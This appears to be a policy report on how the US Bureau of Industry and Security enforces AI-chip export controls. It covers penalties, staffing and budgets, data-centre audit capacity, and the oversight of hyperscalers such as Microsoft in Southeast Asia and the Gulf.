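Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that total BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. None of the fines he and Peters cited was for AI chips.

| Company | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List |
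| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Illegal exports of chip-design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Diversion of microelectronics and car software to a company on the Entity List |
| Exyte Management | $1.5 million | Failure to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List |

These cases have some relevance to AI chips. Exyte's fine, although small, is a precedent for penalising a company over transfers that never crossed a border. Peters called the $252 million Applied Materials settlement a statutory maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions and so implies about $126 million of illegal exports. But each case involved an established company with a reputation and a business to protect, and BIS would find it much harder to collect that much from a smuggler's shell company.

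The $324 million is also hard to reconcile with the fiscal-year figures that Peters gave Congress. He put criminal and administrative penalties at a combined $192 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, The Free Press Journal reported. Forfeitures in criminal cases added over $81 million, and restitution another $5 million. The total is about $278 million, $46 million less than the $324 million. The Applied Materials settlement can't explain the gap, because BIS announced it in February 2026.

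The most likely explanation is that Kessler was using calendar years and counting some money from criminal cases. He also said that by July 2026 BIS had doubled its 2025 administrative penalties. If all $324 million had been administrative, the 2026 total would have been about $650 million by then. The known fines are far lower, with Applied Materials and Bosch together accounting for $288 million. If the 2025 administrative total was mostly Cadence's $95 million, those two fines would be more than enough to double it. In that case, courts imposed much of the $324 million in penalties that Kessler credited to BIS.

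In their joint statement, the departments call the rise "an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", but Kessler compared it only with 2024. In April 2023, also under President Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. One or two large cases can change a year's total so much that comparing two single years gives weak evidence of a change in enforcement, and even weaker evidence of a change for AI chips.

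### What Congress can demand from BIS

Most of BIS's decisions are secret, so Congress is one of the few outside bodies that can check whether BIS acts on what it finds. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to give the responsible committees information obtained under the export rules if the chairman or the senior minority member asks. This is unusually useful to the minority, which normally can't issue subpoenas. The act generally bars committees from publishing the information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest.

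Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power on 23 July 2026. Her demand, described in the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), concerned chip factories (foundries). Huawei had used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. In January 2025 BIS responded with a rule that made foundries treat advanced chips as needing an export licence unless certain checks had been completed. Warren argued that the rule depended on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. Without that requirement, a foundry could again make chips for an unvetted company in a third country.

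Her argument is sound as a criticism of the rules' design, because a presumption that a chip needs a licence achieves little if BIS isn't enforcing the licence requirement. It doesn't show that any foundry had used the gap. BIS's November rule requires foreign foundries to carry out due diligence, which addresses at least part of her complaint. If BIS is slow to answer such a demand, a minority senator can do little beyond seeking publicity and asking questions at hearings.

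Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further on 19 November by publishing licence information for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS granted the approvals within a six-month period.

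That is more than six times the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Fewer chips may be delivered than approved, since companies use only about half of their export licences. Even so, BIS may have to verify what happens to far more approved chips in China than smugglers bring in.

Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list does not ban exports to them, but it makes it more important to check the promise to keep the chips from military users. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. If BIS had the same suspicions, it could have refused those applications or visited the companies first, which would have been much easier than recovering the chips later.

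Mast's disclosure covers only China, not Malaysia or Singapore. Congressional Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, when senators can ask him who told the agents to clear their contact with Nvidia through Kessler.

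## How many audits the staff and budget allow

BIS already counts exported goods at foreign sites, and with outside help it could also test a data centre's security and trace its tenants. But it has few people to do this. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million to cover everything BIS controls, from rifles to GPUs. Only about 25 of its officials worked abroad.

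### Growth since 2013

GAO reported in June 2025 that the number of funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Less than half of the increase went to export controls. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that keeps foreign adversaries' technology out of American networks and cars. The enforcement unit grew from 171 positions to 247, while Export Administration, the unit that handles licences, gained one position.

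| Fiscal year | BIS funding | BIS positions | Enforcement positions | Officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $94 million | 403 | 171 | Not published |
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 | 247 | 11 or 12 (in 2025) |
| 2026 | $235 million | About 612 | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | 1,077 | 669 | 65 |

The administration's request for 2027 would more than double the enforcement unit, and Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that its budget would rise to $301 million. The request would bring BIS to a total of 1,077 positions, though Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* describes it as adding that many. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) lists 465 new positions: 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers, 40 export control officers and 40 people for tariff investigations.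 Subtracting these from the total leaves about 612 positions in 2026. BIS used the same wording a year earlier, when it asked for "$303 million and 830 positions", and the tables in its 2026 budget request show that 830 was the total.

Funded positions may also be vacant. BIS had 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024. Its headcount then fell by 101, or 19%, according to government personnel data cited in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an early 2026 Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. That would leave about 430 people for some 612 positions. BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, but even then it would need to hire more than 500 others to reach 1,077.

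### From 12 officers abroad to 25

In mid-2025, BIS counted 12 export control officers, posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Kamlager-Dove gives 11 for the same year, and a single vacancy would explain the difference. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that Kessler wanted to raise the number to 30 in fiscal 2026. Congress gave BIS less than half of the budget increase it had requested.

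Kessler's figure of 25 for July 2026 therefore probably consists of the original 12 and about 13 new posts. He seems to have been counting only export control officers, because the planned rise from 25 to 65 matches the 40 officers in the 2027 request, although his phrase "enforcement officials stationed overseas" could include other staff. It is less certain that all 25 had started work, because he gave the number alongside funded positions, and a new officer needs a security clearance, training and the US ambassador's agreement before working at an embassy.

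### What Congress has provided for 2027

Congress has not passed a full-year budget for BIS for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still labelled its 12 November text a draft for markup.

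BIS is operating under a stopgap law that runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027 and includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for Commerce. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so BIS could operate for almost half of fiscal 2027 on a budget of about $235 million a year.

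Much the same happened the year before. BIS asked for $303 million for 2026, and a Senate committee offered $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) records that BIS received $235 million, in an act the president signed on 23 January 2026. Nearly a third of the fiscal year had passed by then, which left BIS too little time to post many new officers abroad before the year ended in September.

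Kamlager-Dove's amendment of June 2026 would have required BIS to keep at least 30 export control officers at US embassies and consulates for five years. There is no public sign that the House adopted it. The amendment included no money, and because 25 posts were already funded, it would have added only about five. Its main effect would have been to stop a later administration from cutting the number.

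### Nobody has worked out how many people the job needs

GAO found that BIS has no long-term plan for its workforce. BIS last made a bureau-wide assessment in 2016, which estimated how long each activity took and was supposed to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. BIS stopped mentioning the assessment in its budget requests after 2017. It couldn't confirm to GAO whether anyone had used the assessment, because the employees involved had left.

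BIS officials said that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead, which is understandable given how Congress has funded the bureau. But an unpredictable budget doesn't prevent BIS from measuring how many days a check takes, and GAO found that BIS's workload figures leave this out. For example, they show that end-use checks rose from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, but not how much work those checks took. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for a newer assessment in March 2024, but it did not give GAO the model.

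Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The request for 65 officials abroad may be sensible, but BIS has not published any calculation showing why it needs that number.

### How slow licensing weakens monitoring

Licensing staff write the licence conditions, which determine much of what an inspector can later check. Transport Topics reported that nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration left over about a year, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of Export Administration's 12 most senior posts changed hands after the start of 2025.

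Licensing decisions also seem to have slowed. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, while members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The first average covers all goods and the second covers older chips and advanced chips going to allies, so they don't prove that the wait doubled for everyone. The number of licences BIS processed also fell by about 25% in 2025. A person familiar with the bureau attributed this partly to a 15% drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. The drop in applications could account for more than half of the fall. The shutdown began in October, so it can't explain the delays in the first half of the year. A pause in licensing in effect in March is a more likely cause.

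Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which earlier heads of BIS rarely did. The person familiar with the bureau agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

The November 2026 rule makes these delays more serious for AI chips. Existing sites with large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If BIS takes 76 days to process an application, operators needed to apply by 3 December 2026, two weeks after the rule took effect. If applications are still pending at the deadline, BIS may have to cut off operators that applied in good faith, extend the deadline or rush approvals. Rushed approvals would be the worst outcome for monitoring, because they could produce vague licences that give inspectors little to enforce.

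BIS has also issued licences without conditions that the reviewing agencies had agreed on. Defense Department officials showed GAO seven examples. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them, and said that the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the deal. That may be true of all five, but the other agencies found out only when they looked up old licences as precedents. Otherwise, they could have gone on assuming that inspectors could enforce conditions that weren't in the licences.

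Licensing and enforcement also compete for the same experts. According to BIS's 2026 budget request, 33 technical staff in Export Administration supported about 150 criminal investigators by determining whether particular goods needed a licence. Having fewer of these staff therefore slows both licensing and investigations.

### How many data centres BIS could audit

Officers made about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or some 1,620. That is about 135 for each of the 12 officers, or one every 1.6 working days, including travel and paperwork. Most of these must have been brief visits, and an officer can make several on one trip. The 1,400 checks in fiscal 2024 come to about 127 for each of 11 officers, but this overstates their workload because special agents and embassy staff made some of the checks.

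A data centre takes longer. BIS has not published how much longer, so the estimate below rests on assumptions:

- An official works 220 days a year and spends a quarter of them, or 55 days, on AI data centres. The rest go to other goods and to work with host governments and companies.
- A hardware check takes one officer six days: two to prepare the list of serial numbers, one to travel, two on site and one to write the report.
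- A full audit also covers security and remote customers, and takes 50 days of work. Four specialists each spend five days on site and two travelling, which makes 28 days. The other 22 go to preparation, tracing customers' owners and writing up the results.

The number of officials needed is then:

officials needed = sites × days per site ÷ 55

| Overseas sites, each visited once a year | Hardware checks: days of work | Hardware checks: officials needed | Full audits: days of work | Full audits: officials needed |
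|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 11 | 5,000 | 91 |
| 300 | 1,800 | 33 | 15,000 | 273 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 109 | 50,000 | 909 |

BIS could check the hardware at about 230 sites a year with 25 officials, or nearly 600 with 65. Even without the 2027 increase, it could therefore count servers at a useful number of data centres if it had the addresses and the host governments agreed.

On the same assumptions, 25 officials could complete 27 full audits a year and 65 could complete 71. Even if all 65 did nothing else, they would complete only 286. The assumed 50 days per audit could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but at 25 days, 65 officials would still complete only 143 a year alongside their other work. BIS would also have to find network engineers and forensic accountants for many of those days.

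BIS doesn't have to treat every site alike, however. If there were 300 sites, it could fully audit the 30 that seem most important and check only the hardware at the other 270. This would take 3,120 days of work, which 65 officials could do in a quarter of their time. But a Chinese customer hiding behind resellers might choose one of the 270. BIS could reduce that risk by picking some of the 30 at random each year.

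Private auditors would let BIS do more with the same staff. If private firms audited all 300 sites, BIS might spend three days reviewing each report and repeat 15 of the audits itself. That would take 1,650 days of staff time, or about 30 officials each spending a quarter of their time, and the audits would cover customers and security at every site.

BIS has not published how many overseas sites hold controlled chips, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. The licence applications that the November rule requires should give BIS a better count, at least for new shipments to the five countries.

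### How the government tracks exported weapons

The State and Defense Departments have tracked exported American weapons for decades, and they do it in very different ways.

| Programme | What it covers | Who makes the checks | How they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | Dual-use goods and some firearms | Mostly export control officers | Shipments that look risky |
| Blue Lantern (State) | Arms that companies sell abroad under licence | Mostly embassy staff | Licences and shipments that look risky |
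| Golden Sentry (Defense) | Arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments | Mostly military staff at embassies | Routine checks, with regular inventories of the most sensitive weapons |

Blue Lantern more closely matches BIS's current work. It covers private sales and makes a few hundred checks a year, fewer than BIS does. There is little reason to think that BIS would find more missing chips by copying it.

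Golden Sentry would be a better model for AI data centres. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, US staff compare serial numbers with a central record and inspect the locks, fences and guards at the storage site. The foreign government agrees to this when it accepts the weapons, so inspectors don't have to negotiate access afterwards. BIS could create a similar record by having manufacturers register the serial number and destination of every controlled GPU server.

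Consent to inspections would be harder to get for GPUs than for missiles, because private companies buy most GPUs without their governments signing anything. The US government could ask for inspection rights when it negotiates chip deals with other governments. It has made chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, though the licence requirements are confidential. A serial-number inventory is also less useful for GPUs, because a GPU can have a new user every hour, while a missile normally stays in a bunker under one army's control.

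Golden Sentry also has trouble when deliveries rise quickly. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine. Counting weapons is unusually hard in a war zone, but BIS also faces a rapid rise in deliveries, with AI hardware arriving in Southeast Asia much faster than the agency is hiring.

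### Is money the main limit?

Kessler says that BIS's enforcement resources are "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". His best evidence is that BIS's field agents handle an average of 23 cases each, according to the 2026 budget request, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10. *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to provide the whole $215 million increase for 2027. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, Roll Call reported. However, penalty income depends heavily on a few very large cases.

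More money would help, but the 2027 request would spend most of it on work other than auditing data centres. Of the 465 new positions, 290 are for enforcement agents in the United States, 40 are for export control officers abroad, and 40 are for tariff investigations. The 38 engineers would decide whether goods need licences and testify in criminal cases. None of the listed positions is for testing a data centre's network or tracing its tenants. This is a defensible choice, because agents in the United States can do a lot about smugglers who buy from American suppliers, but it would leave BIS with little capacity for full audits.

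That capacity would be fairly cheap. BIS's 2026 request assigned $19.5 million to overseas enforcement. If that money was meant to cover the 30 officers BIS proposed, each would cost about $650,000 a year. At that rate, the 68 full-time auditors needed for 300 full audits a year would cost about $44 million, which is about a tenth of the 2027 request and less than the reported price of nine racks in the planned ByteDance cluster. BIS could fund the team from the Senate's $414.2 million if it hired somewhat fewer agents at home.

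Hiring would take longer than finding the money. BIS had well over 100 unfilled positions in early 2026, and people who can audit a GPU cluster can usually earn far more at a cloud company. BIS has also lost staff who knew about chips. The person familiar with the bureau described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs. Even if that is accurate, BIS still has to replace their expertise.

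The need for foreign consent also limits how many audits BIS can do, and BIS has been cutting the staff who could help with it. Its International Policy Office, which worked with allies on export controls, was completely vacant by early 2026, several people told Bloomberg. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Chip sellers and cloud operators hold most of the records, so talking to them less could deprive BIS of some of the information it needs to choose which sites to audit.

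Money is probably not the main obstacle to counting servers. BIS could check a couple of hundred sites a year with the 25 officials it reports, so getting the sites' addresses and consent to visit matters more. BIS lacks the people and skills for full audits, and the 2027 budget would fix this only if BIS spent part of it on auditors.

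## What changes when US hyperscalers run the data centres

BIS has the most trouble with operators it barely knows, in countries where American courts can't help it. It has more power over the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that run very large cloud data centres around the world. BIS can subpoena their headquarters, fine them and expect them to pay. US policy increasingly uses this power by giving American companies easier access to chips abroad in return for reports. The reports make it easier to find out where the chips are, but reveal much less about who is using them.

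### Skipping the licence in five countries

The November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil does not apply to chips for American companies. A Malaysian cloud company that wants a GB200 rack in Johor has to wait for BIS's decision, while Microsoft can install the same rack there without a licence. BIS requires reports in return for this exemption.

| | Reports under the exclusion | BIS's older reports on sensitive exports |
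|---|---|---|
| Who files | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | The exporter |
| How often | Monthly | Twice a year |
| Transactions | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers to American companies in the five countries | Exports only |
| Contents | "Certain reporting requirements", which BIS's summary of the rule does not list | Includes the type of item and the number of units |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule requires whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips to file the reports. Stan, who says the reports are monthly, describes the American companies as filing them. Morrison Foerster is probably right, because the EAR usually put such duties on the party making the shipment. That party is often the American company itself. If Amazon sends servers from its Singapore data centre to Johor, it is both the reexporter and the recipient. But if a Taiwanese manufacturer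 ships a rack straight to Amazon in Malaysia, BIS would rely on the manufacturer to report it.

What exporters report matters more than how often they report it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already collects the twice-yearly reports to meet US commitments under the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries share information about exports of arms and dual-use goods. A monthly report with the same few details would show that 144 GPUs had gone to an American company in Malaysia, but not which building they went to. An inspector would need the address and the serial numbers. BIS would also have to ask about later moves, because a company that shifts servers between two of its own buildings in Johor, for the same use, may not have made a transfer in the legal sense.

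The exclusion depends on nationality, so a two-year-old GPU rental company in Texas seems to qualify on the same terms as Microsoft. BIS mentions no minimum size or security standard in its summary. The universal validated end user status of January 2025 also favoured American companies, but they had to accept a detailed security baseline first. By dropping the licence, BIS has given up its main opportunity to set security conditions for the companies likely to install the most hardware.

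An American address is also weak evidence that a company follows export rules, as the guilty pleas in the Texas smuggling case show. A smuggler could set up an American company to receive chips in Malaysia, so BIS has to check that the company's headquarters is a real office and find out who ultimately owns the company.

The rule's separate control on remote access still applies to American companies, so they could need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Johor.

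### The Gulf, where American companies still need licences

The exclusion does not cover Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Both are in Country Group D:4, for which the November rule restored the older licence requirement. BIS can therefore use a licence to set conditions for Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, but it can no longer do so in Johor.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a November 2025 blog post that the company had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, in the UAE under the Biden administration. He wrote that in September 2025 Commerce licensed Microsoft to ship newer GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The GB300 shipment is probably between 5,000 and 7,500 actual GPUs, depending on how Microsoft did the conversion.

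Later that November, Commerce announced approvals for two locally owned companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

| Recipient | Approval | Amount | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Biden administration | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 107 million |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 302 million |
| G42 | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 2.1 billion |
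| Humain | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 2.1 billion |

On these figures, the two Gulf companies could buy about ten times as much computing power as Microsoft had obtained for the UAE. That is surprising, because the plan was to rely mostly on American operators. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Later approvals may have brought the proportions closer to that plan, but BIS doesn't routinely publish licences.

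The public knows little about the security terms. Commerce said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 signed an assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft says it covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and know-your-customer checks. These are the right subjects, but the list doesn't show whether a US official can enter the server hall or see a customer's name.

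"American-operated" can describe several arrangements. Microsoft runs its own cloud in the UAE but is placing some of its new capacity in buildings owned by Khazna, a G42 subsidiary. G42 is responsible for building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its computing. An auditor would need to find out who hires the guards, who can log in as an administrator and who owns the chips, because these could be three different companies.

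Size alone wouldn't make the hardware at Stargate UAE hard to check. The site's one gigawatt could power at most about 600,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, before accounting for the power needed for cooling. That is nearly 17 times as many GPUs as in the planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, but a random sample of 150 trays would work about as well there as at a smaller site. Checking the customers would be much harder, because a cluster that large could hide thousands of small tenants or a few dozen large ones.

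### How much of the hardware these companies own

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta uses most of its chips itself, so the share owned by the four cloud companies is lower. But Microsoft controls more computing power than it owns, because it also rents GPUs from smaller cloud companies.

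The split between home and abroad is less certain because the companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have in each country. Researchers at Oxford University counted the cloud locations that offer AI chips to outside customers. American companies operated 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a June 2025 New York Times report. But the count includes sites in the companies' home countries, and a small hall in Singapore counts as much as a huge campus in Virginia.

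Another Epoch AI study found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers in March 2025. The study covered only a fraction of the world's total, but it suggests that the hyperscalers keep most of their chips at home. Their share of the hardware abroad, which BIS has to monitor, could therefore be well below two-thirds. The new exclusion may raise that share by giving them a faster route to new chips in five countries.

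BIS also has less independent evidence about some of these chips. It can compare Microsoft's inventory of Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia's sales records. But Google and Amazon design many of their own AI chips, and when Google installs its chips in its own data centre in Singapore, there is no outside seller whose records BIS could check. BIS would have to get production records from the manufacturers and work out how many chips should exist.

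### Why BIS might prefer to supervise Microsoft

A hyperscaler has little reason to smuggle GPUs because it has customers waiting for them and can earn money from them legally for years. The defendants the Justice Department has named in smuggling cases are mostly brokers, resellers and people linked to a server maker. Megaspeed drew suspicion partly because its purchases were so large for a little-known company with unclear owners. Large purchases by Amazon would not raise the same suspicion, since the company is well known and its ownership is clear.

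Supervising one large company can also take much less work than supervising many small ones. Suppose BIS wants to audit 20 sites. If each belongs to a different operator, full audits at 50 days each would take 1,000 days. A hyperscaler with 20 sites probably manages its customer accounts, administrators and network settings through common systems. BIS could audit those systems once, allowing a generous 150 days, and then spend six days checking the hardware at each site, for a total of 270 days, or about a quarter as much. These figures are assumptions, and BIS would still need to test the doors and guards at some of the sites, but the saving could be much smaller than this estimate and still be large.

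US courts also have jurisdiction over the parent company. Its lawyers and compliance staff already deal with sanctions and federal security rules, so BIS doesn't need to explain the EAR before asking them a question. A Malaysian company may have only one person working part-time on compliance, or nobody.

How much a hyperscaler stands to lose depends on the penalty. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so a fine of $252 million, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, would equal less than eight hours of revenue. A fine of twice the value of an illegal $2.5 billion deployment would be $5 billion, which would matter even to Microsoft. Losing easy access to new GPUs in Southeast Asia might worry it more, since customers could move to Amazon or Google.

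### The 2023 email breach

Microsoft's security record is the most damaging evidence against relying on hyperscalers. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department enforces the chip controls.

The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that show an email service that a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after the manual replacement process caused an outage, and had not retired the 2016 key.

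The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up by the Department of Homeland Security, concluded in 2024 that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. The State Department discovered it using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

Microsoft's explanation was also wrong. In September 2023 it said that the hackers had probably obtained the key from a file saved after a software crash. It later realised that it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but did not correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft may have been careless rather than dishonest, but the effect on BIS would be similar. If a hyperscaler reported that a missing rack had gone for repair, BIS might wait months to learn that the company had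 been guessing.

Although the breach concerned email rather than GPUs, it shows how one fault in a shared system can affect customers around the world, even if each building is physically secure. The common systems that would save BIS so much auditing also create this risk. If BIS's 150-day central audit missed a weakness in how administrators log in, BIS would have missed it at all 20 sites.

The review also provides some evidence in favour of supervision. Microsoft cooperated, although the board had no power to subpoena it, and later gave customers access to more logs at no extra cost. It also tied part of its executives' pay to security. The US government would have found it much harder to get the same answers from a small cloud company in Johor. But the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so this form of outside review is no longer available.

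### Engineers in China

In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to American "digital escorts" who had security clearances and entered the commands for them. Many of the escorts lacked the skill to recognise a harmful command.

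Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Defense Department work within days. ProPublica then reported that such engineers had also supported less sensitive systems for other agencies, including parts of the Commerce Department. There is no public evidence that any of them used this access to spy or cause damage.

Microsoft's disclosure to the government is more relevant to BIS than the engineers' conduct. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had given the Pentagon earlier in 2025. It found that the plan described escorted access but omitted the most important fact, that some of the engineers were in China. An official could have read the plan and found nothing false in it without learning where those engineers were.

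A hyperscaler's monthly report or yearly certificate to BIS could be accurate and still omit who has remote access to the chips. A hyperscaler can truthfully report that all its GPUs in Malaysia are in locked halls with cleared guards while an engineer in Shenzhen has administrator access to them. To detect this, BIS has to ask where the administrators are and compare the answer with login records.

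### American ownership and Chinese customers

Even an operator with perfect security can serve a customer that BIS is trying to exclude. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, four of which named Amazon's cloud. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account, through a Chinese intermediary, to use A100 and H100 chips. This was legal, because renting computing power was not an export, and the amount was far below today's threshold. But it shows that the customer named in a hyperscaler's contract can be an intermediary for the actual user.

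Hyperscalers also have commercial reasons to want Chinese customers. Oracle warned investors in June 2024 that a US ban on TikTok, then owned by ByteDance, could reduce its revenue, because it supplied TikTok with cloud services. An operator that depends on a customer has a reason not to question what the customer says it does with the GPUs, for example that it only uses them to recommend videos.

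An earlier settlement is better evidence that selling through resellers can leave a hyperscaler unsure who its customers are. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay the Commerce and Treasury Departments about $3.3 million for selling software and services to people and companies under US restrictions, many of them in Russia and Crimea. Treasury counted 1,339 apparent violations of its sanctions. Microsoft often sold through local partners and didn't have complete information about the final customers.

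Microsoft had found the violations, reported them and improved its checks, as supporters of relying on hyperscalers would hope. However, the violations had gone on for about seven years, and the payment was tiny for a company of its size. A prohibited customer could train several generations of AI models in that time, so BIS needs to learn about such a customer within weeks.

### Would BIS punish a company it needs?

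The Commerce Department promotes the companies that BIS is supposed to police. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, cloud services and models. Hyperscalers are obvious partners for this programme. If BIS found a serious violation at one of them, a penalty could delay projects that the Commerce Secretary had announced.

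The evidence that BIS would hold back is mixed. Its fines against Applied Materials, Cadence and Seagate show that it will punish large American companies. But in its May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) let "bona fide" operators keep using chips that may have needed a licence. This leniency also applied to foreign companies, and switching off working data centres after a year of unclear rules would have been harsh. Still, the guidance shows that BIS becomes more cautious once customers depend on the hardware.

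The Commerce Department could hardly use its heaviest penalty, a denial order, against a US hyperscaler. An order against Microsoft, for example, would disrupt the hospitals, banks and federal agencies that run on its equipment. Everyone involved knows this, so the threat is a weak deterrent.

BIS would do better to rely on penalties it could realistically impose. It could send stop-shipment letters requiring licences for one company's chips in one country, which would put that company in the same position as its Malaysian competitors. The company's existing customers would keep their service, but its rivals would get new GPUs sooner. BIS could also publish the conditions for losing the exclusion in advance, so that enforcing them would look less political.

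### What banks have to report

Banks are a useful comparison because the US government also relies on them to watch their customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report any transaction of $5,000 or more that it notices and suspects involves money laundering or certain other crimes. It normally has 30 days to file this suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The law protects the bank from lawsuits by the customer over the report and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it.

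The reporting duty would not work well alone, since a bank could simply avoid looking. Several other features make it enforceable:

- Banks must have a compliance programme, with a responsible officer and independent testing, and regulators can punish a bad programme without proving that the bank laundered any money.
- Examiners visit regularly and choose transactions and customer files to inspect themselves. At the largest banks, some work on site all year.
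- Regulators can restrict a bank's growth as well as fine it.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its anti-money-laundering failures and agreed to pay about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the size of its American retail business. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. These penalties were far more serious than those in Microsoft's 2023 settlement, but the failure had lasted more than six years despite regular examinations.

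The hyperscalers' new duty is much weaker than that of banks. The monthly reports cover the chips that American companies receive, not suspicious behaviour by the customers who rent them. BIS's rule also calls for due diligence on customers' ownership, but BIS has no examiners who routinely inspect cloud companies' customer files. Banks pay fees that fund one of their main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had about 3,500 staff in 2024. BIS has a few hundred staff and can't charge for licence applications.

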